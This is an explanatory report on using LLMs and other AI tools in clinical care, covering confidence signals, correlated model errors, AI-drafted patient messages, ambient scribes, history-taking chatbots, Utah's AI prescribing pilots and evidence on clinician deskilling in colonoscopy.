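A confidence signal shows clinicians which advice needs the most checking. Qazi and colleagues tested one in their later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). In it, 72 physicians with LLM training faced three deliberate errors across six vignettes. Half saw only ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a percentage rating with a traffic light for each recommendation.

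The rating came from three models, listed in the trial's registration as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Each model rated its confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour. Red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant it was above that accuracy but below 100%, and green meant all three ratings were 100%.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the effect could be very small or quite large. The overall score combines cases with right and wrong advice, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from catching errors. It also doesn't separate the effects of the accuracy figure and the traffic light, because the same physicians saw both.

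The traffic light's task was probably easier in the trial than it would be in a hospital, because the three models were checking errors that the researchers had written. In ordinary use, GPT-5.1 would be rating its own diagnoses, and whatever led it to a wrong one could also lead it to rate that one highly.

### When the rating models share an error

The other two models may share the mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that pairs of LLMs often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a multiple-choice legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

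Suppose ChatGPT makes 50 errors in 1,000 patients and always rates its own answers highly. Each of the other two models misses 20% of these errors. If they miss them independently, both approve 4% of the errors, which means wrong diagnoses for two patients. If the second model also misses 80% of the errors that the first one misses, both approve 16%, which means wrong diagnoses for eight patients. These eight errors are more dangerous than errors with no signal, because the models' agreement gives the physician a reason to relax. One of the two studies of certainty displays in Jackson and colleagues' review found that clinicians did worse when the AI appeared highly certain.

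Averaging can also hide a useful disagreement. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85% and the three ratings are 98%, 97% and 66%, the average is 87% and the light is orange. The colour doesn't show the physician that one model's rating was much lower. In the Colombian study, for 98.4% of questions at least one of the 15 models was right, so a single model's disagreement may be worth showing, though showing every disagreement would produce more false warnings.

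A hospital can reduce these risks by not letting the model that gives the advice help rate it, and by adding checks that don't depend on an LLM's opinion. For example, software can confirm that a blood result cited in the advice is in the patient's record. Testing the colour signal with deliberately inserted errors isn't enough, so the hospital should also collect the model's real errors and count how many get a reassuring colour.

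### Friction before acceptance

Designers can also make advice slightly harder to accept by adding a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick, intuitive judgement and makes the person think the case through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, with examples such as checklists, diagnostic "time-outs" and having to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. Asking for a clinician's own judgement before showing the advice works the same way.

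In an experiment described in the same paper, people who had to consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong over-relied on the AI less than people who only saw explanations. But the steps that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones users found most frustrating, and too much interruption can make performance worse. This evidence comes from general research on people working with AI, and clinicians with a full waiting room may just type "agree" in a compulsory text box.

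The time this step takes each day depends on how often it appears. If a doctor accepts 60 pieces of advice a day and needs 20 seconds to type a reason for each, the doctor spends 20 minutes typing reasons. If the software requires a reason only for the six that contradict the doctor's first answer, that falls to two minutes. Penda's tool similarly makes review compulsory only for red comments.

Any extra step, such as giving a reason, should also apply both when clinicians accept the advice and when they override it. If they must give a reason only for overrides, agreeing becomes easier, which encourages over-reliance. Requiring a reason only for acceptance discourages them from taking good advice.

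### Advice during the consultation

Some assistants give advice while the patient is still talking, which leaves the doctor no natural moment to commit to a judgment or pause. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested one such assistant with 13 Spanish family doctors. The doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose voices and answers came from an LLM. In 140 of these consultations, the assistant transcribed the conversation and showed a changing list of diagnoses with questions to ask and examinations to consider.

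The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, these included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). The doctors working without the assistant had no reference materials, so the gain over ordinary practice would probably be smaller. At least one author lists an affiliation with the company that makes the assistant.

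The study also has a good way to check for over-reliance, because the assistant produced suggestions in every consultation but doctors saw them only in the assisted ones. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 assisted consultations (56.9%) and in 19 of 47 where the suggestion was hidden (40.4%). Doctors would therefore often have made the same mistake anyway, and seeing the suggestion may have added about 17 percentage points. This difference suggests over-reliance but doesn't prove it, because it was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8).

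Consultations with the assistant lasted 10.7% longer, or about 35 seconds. The assistant seemed to help most in the hardest cases, and doctors did 7.7 points worse with it in the easiest quarter. The researchers defined difficulty by how doctors had done without help, so chance may have exaggerated the pattern. Still, a hospital could reasonably hide the diagnoses until the doctor has finished taking the history, while showing suggested questions throughout. Nobody has yet compared this with showing both throughout.

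### A worked configuration

Suppose Mrs Pryce's hospital is setting up the LLM that suggests diagnoses to junior doctors in the emergency department. The settings below are one reasonable choice. No trial has tested them together, so the hospital should run a seeded-error test on them before using them with patients.

| Setting | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| When the model answers | As soon as the first notes and results are in the record, before it receives the doctor's diagnosis | Models tend to repeat a diagnosis they have seen |
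| When the doctor sees the answer | After entering one to three diagnoses, or at once if the model suspects something that could kill within the hour | Committing first may protect against wrong advice, but an urgent warning should not wait |
| Form | One leading diagnosis and one next step, with any difference from the doctor's list marked | Physicians handled a single recommendation better than several options, and a marked difference shows where to look |
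| Explanation | Two or three findings for and against, each linked to the record or to something the doctor can examine | The doctor can check a finding more easily than a fluent argument |
| Confidence | The tool's accuracy on the hospital's own patients, and a warning if a different company's model disagrees; no green light | Models share errors, so their agreement should not reassure anyone |
| Friction | A one-line reason if the doctor switches to the model's diagnosis despite a warning, or leaves out a dangerous diagnosis that it suggested | Limits the extra work to the decisions where a mistake in either direction could do most harm |

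The second setting is the hardest to justify, because the trial by Everett and colleagues slightly favoured showing the advice first. The hospital chooses the opposite order because its junior doctors may be less able to recognise wrong advice, and because recording their first answers lets it check later whether the tool corrected mistakes or caused them. The two groups in that trial differed by 92 seconds per case, which would add about half an hour to the shift of a doctor who sees 20 patients. Typing a few words instead of a full written analysis should take much less time, and the hospital can measure this during the test.

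For Mrs Pryce, the junior doctor enters pneumonia and worsening heart failure as possible diagnoses. The model stored its own answer beforehand, with a blood clot in the lung first, and the screen marks the clot as missing from the doctor's list. The explanation lists her breathlessness and low oxygen level as evidence for a clot and her fever as evidence against it. It also suggests comparing her calves, since the record contains no examination of her legs. A second model rates pneumonia as more likely, so a warning appears beside the advice. The doctor must type a reason to dismiss the clot, which takes about as long as going to look at her legs.

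## Deciding which clinical tasks to hand to AI

The diagnosis tool in Mrs Pryce's emergency department gives advice on a case that a doctor is also working through. Other tools do the task themselves and leave the clinician to approve the result or, in a few places, to look at it afterwards. Before handing over a task in this way, a hospital needs to know how accurate the AI is. It should also ask four questions about the task itself:

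- Can a clinician check the output cheaply? The check has to take much less time than the task, and the errors have to be visible to the person checking.
- How bad is an error that nobody catches?
- Does doing the task give the clinician an understanding of the patient that they will need later?
- Does the patient need a person to do it?

A hospital can hand a task to AI if the AI's errors would be mild, even when checking is weak, or if dangerous errors would be easy to spot. Clinicians should keep tasks where errors are both dangerous and hard to spot, unless the AI makes clearly fewer of those errors than they do. Better software therefore strengthens the case for delegation when errors are the main concern, but not when the doctor needs to learn something from the task or the patient needs company.

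| Task | Cheap to check? | Uncaught error | Understanding gained | Need for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replying to routine messages | Yes, if the reply needs no clinical judgement | Usually mild, occasionally fatal | Little, unless the patient reports a symptom | Low, unless the patient is upset or the news is bad |
| Writing the visit note | False statements yes, omissions no | Can mislead everyone who reads the note later | Some, mainly from writing the assessment | Low |
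| Taking the history | Partly, by asking the key questions again | Can point the diagnosis the wrong way | A great deal | Often high |
| Prescribing | Depends on the drug and the facts behind the choice | From a rash to a death | Little for a first acne cream, more for long-term drugs | Varies |

### Replying to routine messages

More than 100 health systems use an LLM to draft replies to messages patients send through online portals. A clinician reads each draft and edits it if necessary before sending it. Biro and colleagues tested this safeguard in a 2025 simulation, *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. On average, physicians missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly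 Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. For each flawed draft, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error, and only one physician corrected all four.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists four errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. Two were a misspelt drug name and outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two could have been fatal. One draft overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and another mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug. Only five physicians caught this last error.

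Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each flawed draft without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital therefore can't use the share of edited drafts to judge how well its staff check them.

After the exercise, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Sánchez suggests that fluent, assured text may seem more reliable than it is, but found no study that had tested this directly. The simulation can't show whether this happened, because every physician worked from drafts and nobody knows how many would have overlooked the clot when writing their own reply.

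In live use, clinicians ignore most AI-drafted replies to patient messages. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 23 studies in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*. English and colleagues found that clinicians used 12% of drafts, and Garcia and colleagues found 20%. In a pilot by Afshar and colleagues, use rose from 17.5% to 35.8% by the follow-up, when nurses had joined, but staff sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. In *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and also found low use and near-universal editing.

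An unused draft reply still takes time to read. If reading one takes 20 seconds (an assumed figure) and clinicians use one draft in five, each draft they use must save 100 seconds to offset the reading time. This may explain why so few studies have found that drafts save time. Garcia and colleagues found no change in the time clinicians spent reading or writing. Tai-Seale and colleagues found that reading took longer, writing took as long as before and the replies were longer. Clinicians in Garcia's pilot did report less exhaustion and a lighter task load. Those are benefits, but a hospital that buys the tool to free up appointments will probably be disappointed.

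In 2026, a Dartmouth-led team reached a similar conclusion about editing from more than 146,000 primary care portal conversations. AI drafts may not consistently reduce clinicians' work and could sometimes add to it, according to the trade publication Patient Care. Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, said AI can sound like a doctor without thinking like one.

In an earlier study, which Hu and colleagues also review, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 draft replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients. The drafts contained more education and fewer direct instructions to act than the physicians' own replies. For example, a draft might explain blood clots well without telling the patient to come in today. About 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

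Current models would probably write fewer dangerous drafts than GPT-4, but Biro and colleagues suspect that the physicians in their study became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine.

It therefore makes sense to hand some inbox messages to AI and not others. An LLM can answer questions about appointment times, forms and opening hours, where a mistake is obvious or harmless. If a message mentions a new symptom, a clinician should decide how urgent it is before seeing any AI draft. Software can sort the messages, and Guo and colleagues describe a live system that routed them accurately and shortened response times. The hospital should test such a system on messages where the symptom is easy to miss, such as one that asks to move an appointment and mentions a swollen calf only at the end.

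Angry or frightened patients also need a person. Baxter and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer messages with a negative tone and judged that some of its replies could inflame the exchange. A reply that delivers bad news is never routine, even when it is short.

### Writing the visit note

An ambient scribe is software that records and transcribes the consultation, then uses an LLM to turn the transcript into a draft note, which the clinician corrects and signs. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 studies of AI documentation. The drafts usually read well and score highly for organisation, but contain false statements and leave things out.

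Omissions in a draft note are harder to catch than false statements. Suppose Mrs Pryce, at a later clinic visit, mentions while putting on her coat that her calf has been sore. If the note contains the words "no leg pain", her doctor can compare them with what she said. If the note doesn't mention her legs, every sentence in it is true and nothing prompts the doctor to remember the remark. The doctor can then find the gap only by recalling the conversation, perhaps after seeing ten more patients.

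Omissions are also more common than false statements. O'Kane and colleagues report that 1.47% of note sentences contained false statements and 3.45% of transcript sentences were omitted. Because a transcript is much longer than a note, the difference in counts is larger than the difference in percentages. If we assume that each consultation produces a transcript of 100 sentences and a note of 30, 100 consultations would give about 44 false statements and 345 omissions.

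Forty-four percent of the false statements were serious enough to change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. That makes about 19 dangerous false statements and 58 dangerous omissions. A false statement is more likely to do harm than an omission, but dangerous omissions would still be about three times as common.

In direct comparisons, AI omitted less than clinicians did, but it added more irrelevant or invented detail. The review also cites a nursing study in which half of the patient problems that staff had discussed aloud never reached the record. AI's omissions therefore matter for how clinicians check an AI draft, but they are a weak reason to go back to typing.

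Ordinary proofreading can catch errors on the page. In notes produced by speech recognition, human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. To find omissions, a doctor needs to compare the draft with something else. The doctor can jot down the two or three most important points before opening the draft, or read the summary aloud while the patient, who also remembers the conversation, is still in the room. O'Kane and colleagues list automatic flagging of likely omissions as a possible future feature.

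Carefully checking an AI scribe's draft can take up much of the time the scribe saves. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, so a doctor who types a note in five minutes saves almost no time. A trial of two commercial scribes found modest changes in documentation time, and only one product did better than usual care. The evidence on burnout is more encouraging, although most studies of this kind had no control group. In the largest survey, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 50.6% to 29.4%.

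The recording can also change what patients tell their doctor. In one study, 81.6% of patients consented after a brief explanation, but only 55.3% after a fuller one that covered data storage and the companies involved. Some said they would censor themselves. If a patient keeps quiet about a symptom, the scribe can't record it and the doctor won't know it's missing.

Much of the note is a record of what people said, and a doctor loses little by handing that part to the AI scribe. But writing the assessment makes the doctor decide which findings matter and what they mean together. A hospital can set up the scribe to leave the assessment blank. The doctor then has to work out why Mrs Pryce is still breathless before signing the note, and is most likely to realise at that point that it doesn't mention her calf.

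### Taking the history

A chatbot can take a patient's history in the waiting room. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of one such chatbot, PreA, in which 2,069 patients visited 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Two-thirds of the patients first talked to PreA on a phone for about three and a half minutes. PreA then produced a report with the history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The specialist read the report before meeting the patient and usually spent about 15 seconds on it.

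Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA on their own and 4.41 minutes without it, a reduction of 28.7%. Patients who used PreA also rated their doctor as more attentive, at 3.87 out of 5 against 3.36. This suggests that having a machine take the history doesn't have to make care feel colder, at least where the alternative is a four-minute consultation with an unfamiliar doctor. But patients knew which group they were in, and specialists in the comparison group received a report containing only the patient's age and sex, so a paper questionnaire might have produced some of the same benefit.

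Because a classifier could barely tell the notes of PreA-assisted consultations from the others, the researchers claim compelling evidence that specialists did not adopt its assessments directly. The test could have missed a good deal, however:

- Specialists read the report on the patient's phone, an arrangement the researchers chose to prevent copying into the notes. A hospital that puts the report in the record system, next to an empty note, can't assume the same result.
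- The analysis used 876 notes, a third of them for testing the classifier, and many were incomplete. Depending on the part of the note, specialists had left roughly a quarter to a third of the entries blank.
- For diagnoses, tests and treatments, the researchers compared how many the specialists had recorded, not which ones. If a specialist replaced a right diagnosis with a wrong one from PreA, the count would stay the same.
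- A doctor can adopt an idea and write it up in their own words.

Other results from the trial suggest that PreA did influence the specialists. Of the 72 who found it useful for decisions, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses as one of the most valuable features. When the researchers could compare a specialist's recorded diagnosis with PreA's, the two agreed more than 90% of the time, though this may be because both were right. To test whether PreA influenced the diagnoses, researchers would need to run it for every patient and hide its report from half of the specialists, as Cusacovich and colleagues did with their assistant's suggestions in simulated consultations.

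A doctor would learn less from reading a chatbot's history of a patient, even a perfect one, than from taking the history themselves. A doctor who asks Mrs Pryce about her breathing hears how many words she manages before pausing, notices which question she avoids and can change direction when an answer sounds odd. The doctor will use this later, when deciding whether she is well enough to go home or explaining what is wrong. If chatbots took every history, doctors could also lose the skill of taking one.

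Mrs Pryce could not have joined the trial, which accepted patients aged 20 to 80 who could communicate by mobile phone. The outpatients who took part were well enough to use a chatbot in a waiting room, so the results support using one for similar patients, chiefly to collect the parts of the history that a doctor can confirm quickly, such as current drugs, allergies and past operations. The doctor should still ask what brought the patient in, preferably before reading PreA's list of diagnoses. The trial did not test splitting the history between chatbot and doctor in this way.

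### Prescribing without a doctor's approval

In October 2026, Utah launched a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a report for Becker's Hospital Review, describes three stages of physician review. According to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026), the pilot covers creams and other topical treatments for mild to moderate acne, and patients with severe or complex acne go to a doctor. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles.

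ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of the program's stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes out. For patients 101 to 500, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system passes to a doctor. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

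How small an error rate could each stage detect? If a share *e* of prescriptions is wrong and reviewers recognise every error they see, the chance of finding at least one error in *n* reviewed prescriptions is

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

Setting this to 95% gives *e* ≈ 3 ÷ *n* unless *n* is very small. After 100 reviews that find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. The monthly prescription numbers in the table are assumed.

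| Stage | Prescriptions reviewed | Error rate with a 95% chance of showing up at least once | Chance of finding an error that affects 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | 100 | 3% | 10% |
| Patients 101 to 500 | 400 | 0.75% | 33% |
| 10% sample, 200 prescriptions a month | 20 a month | 14% | 2% |
| 10% sample, 2,000 prescriptions a month | 200 a month | 1.5% | 18% |

At 200 prescriptions a month, review would become much weaker just as the AI began to work with the least supervision. Nine months of samples would total 180 prescriptions, enough to detect an error rate of about 1.7%. Reviewing a fixed number, such as 100 a month, would avoid this problem while the service is small. Reviewing every reported side effect helps with harms that patients notice, but it would miss a patient who has a different skin disease and stops using the cream without telling anyone.

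The figures also assume that reviewers catch every error. If a reviewer caught only a third of errors, as the physicians in Biro's simulation did, 100 reviews would reliably reveal errors only if the error rate were about 9% or higher. Two reviewers who missed errors independently would lower that threshold to about 5%. Physicians who only audit prescriptions should do better than physicians clearing an inbox, and Nolla could test this by adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the review queue.

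The 95% agreement target is also a loose test in the first stage. If physicians would disagree with 8% of the AI's prescriptions in the long run, the AI would still have about an 18% chance of reaching 95% agreement in a batch of 100, but less than a 2% chance in a batch of 400. Two dermatologists may choose different creams without either making an error, so the reviewers should record which disagreements would have mattered to the patient.

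For acne creams, these limits are tolerable. An uncaught error will usually irritate the skin or waste a few weeks, and the patient can message a physician at any time, who can then correct it. Few doctors learn much about a patient from choosing a first cream. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm and from extending the AI to services outside its approved proposal.

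The same kind of review offers less protection in Utah's earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions. The pilot covers 191 drugs, including psychiatric medications and birth control, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes real-time review for the first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* instead describes review of the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, followed by a random sample of about 10%.

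Reviewing 250 renewals in each class would reliably reveal an error rate of about 1.2%. But 250 reviews spread across all 191 drugs would average little more than one per drug, so reviewers could easily miss a mistake specific to one drug.

In April 2026, Utah's medical board recommended suspending the renewal pilot (Hooper Lundy, *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*). The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argues that every refill calls for reassessment, because the dose may need changing or a new drug may interact with the old one. On this view, automating renewals removes a chance for a doctor to notice that the patient has changed. The argument is strong where doctors do reassess patients, but much weaker where they approve a long queue of refills at the end of the day without opening the records.

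In its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) points out that the AI must pass a case to a physician if the information conflicts, and that patients and pharmacists can always ask for a physician. These safeguards depend on someone noticing a problem. If Mrs Pryce renewed her heart failure drugs this way and blamed her swollen ankles on the hot weather, she might report no change, and the system would have no conflict to detect. For drugs like hers, a hospital could let the AI renew prescriptions between visits but set a date after which it can't renew them until a clinician has examined the patient.

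## Keeping the ability to work without AI

A doctor who hands a task to AI practises it less. If the skill fades, the doctor will struggle when the software is down and may stop noticing its errors. The best-known evidence that clinicians lose skills this way comes from a study of colonoscopy in Poland, and later studies have not confirmed its finding.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The measure was the adenoma detection rate, as in the trials of polyp-marking software. This rate is how often endoscopists (doctors who perform colonoscopies) find at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth. Endoscopists with higher rates better protect their patients from developing and dying of bowel cancer, as Jason Dominitz of the US Veterans Health Administration explains in GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*.

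*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using polyp-marking software in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The software then came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those done on AI-off days in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the change to give staff time to adjust. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

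| | Before AI | After AI arrived, software off | After AI arrived, software on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

The adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) across the 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI. If the fall was real, endoscopists found adenomas in about one fewer patient for every 17 they examined. The rate fell at all four centres, and only four endoscopists improved.

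Endoscopists found about as many advanced adenomas, the ones closest to becoming cancer, as before (0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after). They found cancer in six patients before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out harm, but the study doesn't show that endoscopists missed more of the most dangerous growths.

### Whether AI caused the fall

The endoscopists' workload changed at almost the same time as the software arrived. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres filled the free slots with patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that doctors may have found less simply because they were tired or hurried.

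The patients also differed between the two periods. Those examined without AI in the second period were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of finding an adenoma, and more of them were men, which raises it. Adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged. However, the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients, so the researchers could adjust for it only crudely. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the researchers had no data on withdrawal time, the minutes an endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the instrument out. Busier doctors may have spent less time on this inspection.

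The colonoscopies done with AI also give a reason to doubt deskilling. Their detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the same doctors' rate without AI a few months earlier. If the software had no effect, and heavier workloads or different patients lowered detection equally on all days, both groups in the second period would have had a true rate of about 24%. The observed 22.4% and 25.3% could each differ from that by chance. Deskilling could also have lowered detection on AI days, so these results don't rule it out, but they fit the other explanation about as well.

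Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. An earlier eye-tracking experiment, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, supports this idea by showing that endoscopists' eyes moved less when they had AI. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, propose the term "skill reallocation". They suggest that doctors who rely on software to spot polyps may focus instead on exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. They consider this harmless as long as the hospital preserves the skills doctors need when the software is off or misleading.

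In their published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call the study hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials. They also repeat the suggestion that earlier trials may have made colonoscopy AI look better than it was. Endoscopists who use AI on some patients may become less careful with the others, which would have made results in the comparison groups unusually poor.

A large study at the Veterans Health Administration largely avoids that problem because its comparison hospitals did not receive the software. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the hospitals that received it and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. Loss of skill among the comparison doctors can't explain the software's benefit there.

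### Studies that found no lasting loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori also co-authored the Polish study. The Norwegian team counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. This measure needs no laboratory report but depends on judging size by eye.

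| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced (more than 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. But by a rough calculation from the confidence interval, the experienced group's result is compatible with anything from a five-percentage-point fall to a two-point rise, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one.

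The studies also differed in that the Norwegians had stopped using AI altogether by the last phase, whereas the Polish endoscopists were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of ability may disappear once doctors stop using the software. That would make permanent damage less likely, but if a hospital's software suddenly fails, its doctors will be in the same position as the Polish endoscopists, because they were using it the day before.

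A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to that situation. It followed one hospital for three years after the hospital put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, and covered 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 endoscopists (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026). In the rooms without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, and those who started with low rates showed no significant change. But three years of ordinary experience could have hidden some loss. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that developers of the software were on the study team.

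What doctors find may also change while their detection rate stays steady. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, notes that doctors found larger adenomas more often in the rooms without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. It suggests that the software draws attention to trivial growths. But the patients weren't randomly assigned, and it would be surprising if boxes on a screen made doctors overlook half of all cancers. Unmeasured differences between the patients seem at least as likely an explanation.

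### Trainees who learn with AI from the start

The Polish study provides no evidence about never-skilling, because all its endoscopists were experienced. Trainees have no earlier performance to serve as a baseline, so researchers have to compare them with people who trained without AI.

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six new endoscopists in Poland, three who had trained with polyp-marking software and three who had trained without it. All had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. In the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each then performed alone without AI, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. Their detection rate for sessile lesions, which are flat and easy to miss, was also higher, at 12.5% compared with 7.1%.

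This is the opposite of never-skilling, but the evidence is weaker than the 6,000 patients suggest, because only six doctors took part and they were not randomly assigned to their training. If we assume that endoscopists' true rates typically lie about five percentage points from the average, two groups of three would differ by at least as much as these did about one time in five, even if the training made no difference.

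The inexperienced Norwegians did not clearly get better or worse either. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the software was removed, and all seven had many more months of practice by then. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools five randomised trials and finds that detection was 6.9 percentage points higher with the software on. This shows that the software helps trainees while they use it, but not that they learn from it.

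Evidence of poorer learning comes from outside medicine. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic had 52 software engineers do a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the assisted engineers averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assisted group did particularly badly at diagnosing errors in code, the skill they would need to supervise the assistant.

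These results may differ because the tools give different kinds of help. Polyp software marks a spot for the trainee to examine, so the trainee can learn from each mark. A coding assistant, or an LLM that gives a junior doctor a diagnosis, can replace the reasoning that the user would have learned from. None of the studies reviewed here directly compares the two kinds of help in medicine, so hospitals should be cautious about applying the encouraging colonoscopy results to diagnosis.

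### What clinicians fear

Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026) found that 77% of doctors and 70% of nurses were concerned about deskilling. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 203 US doctors and 152 nurses from online panels in March 2026. In samples this small, the gap between doctors and nurses could be due to chance. Wolters Kluwer sells clinical reference products that compete with general-purpose AI tools, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

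The survey measured concern but did not test skills. Lenharo reports that clinicians worried about losing their own skills, but the published question was only how concerned they were about deskilling, so some may have been thinking of colleagues or students. In another survey of physicians, reported in EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern*, 70% were very or somewhat concerned about skill loss among today's medical students and residents. These figures are useful to a hospital mainly because they suggest that staff would accept some practice without AI.

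### The case for letting some skills lapse

Doctors have let skills go before without obvious regret. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Chehade says in Tanner's article that 15 or 20 years later "they don't need to open the belly", because surgeons can now handle many of those complications without open surgery.

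The example supports a narrower conclusion than Chehade's "history repeats itself". Open surgery became less necessary because surgeons gained another way to deal with many complications, one they had to learn themselves. Patients with other complications still need someone who can open the abdomen, but a hospital can keep that ability in a few specialists without requiring it of every surgeon.

The argument works for AI where the hospital has a fallback other than the clinician's old skill. If polyp software fails, the hospital can postpone a routine colonoscopy until the next day, but it can't postpone Mrs Pryce's diagnosis when she arrives short of breath. The fallback also has to cover errors the doctor may not notice, such as the software overlooking a polyp, as well as obvious failures such as a blank screen.

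### Deciding which skills to keep

Outages alone rarely justify giving up a useful tool. Let *q* be the share of patients treated with the AI off, *g* the gain in detection when it is on and *d* the loss when it is off. The average change for all patients is

(1 − *q*) × *g* − *q* × *d*.

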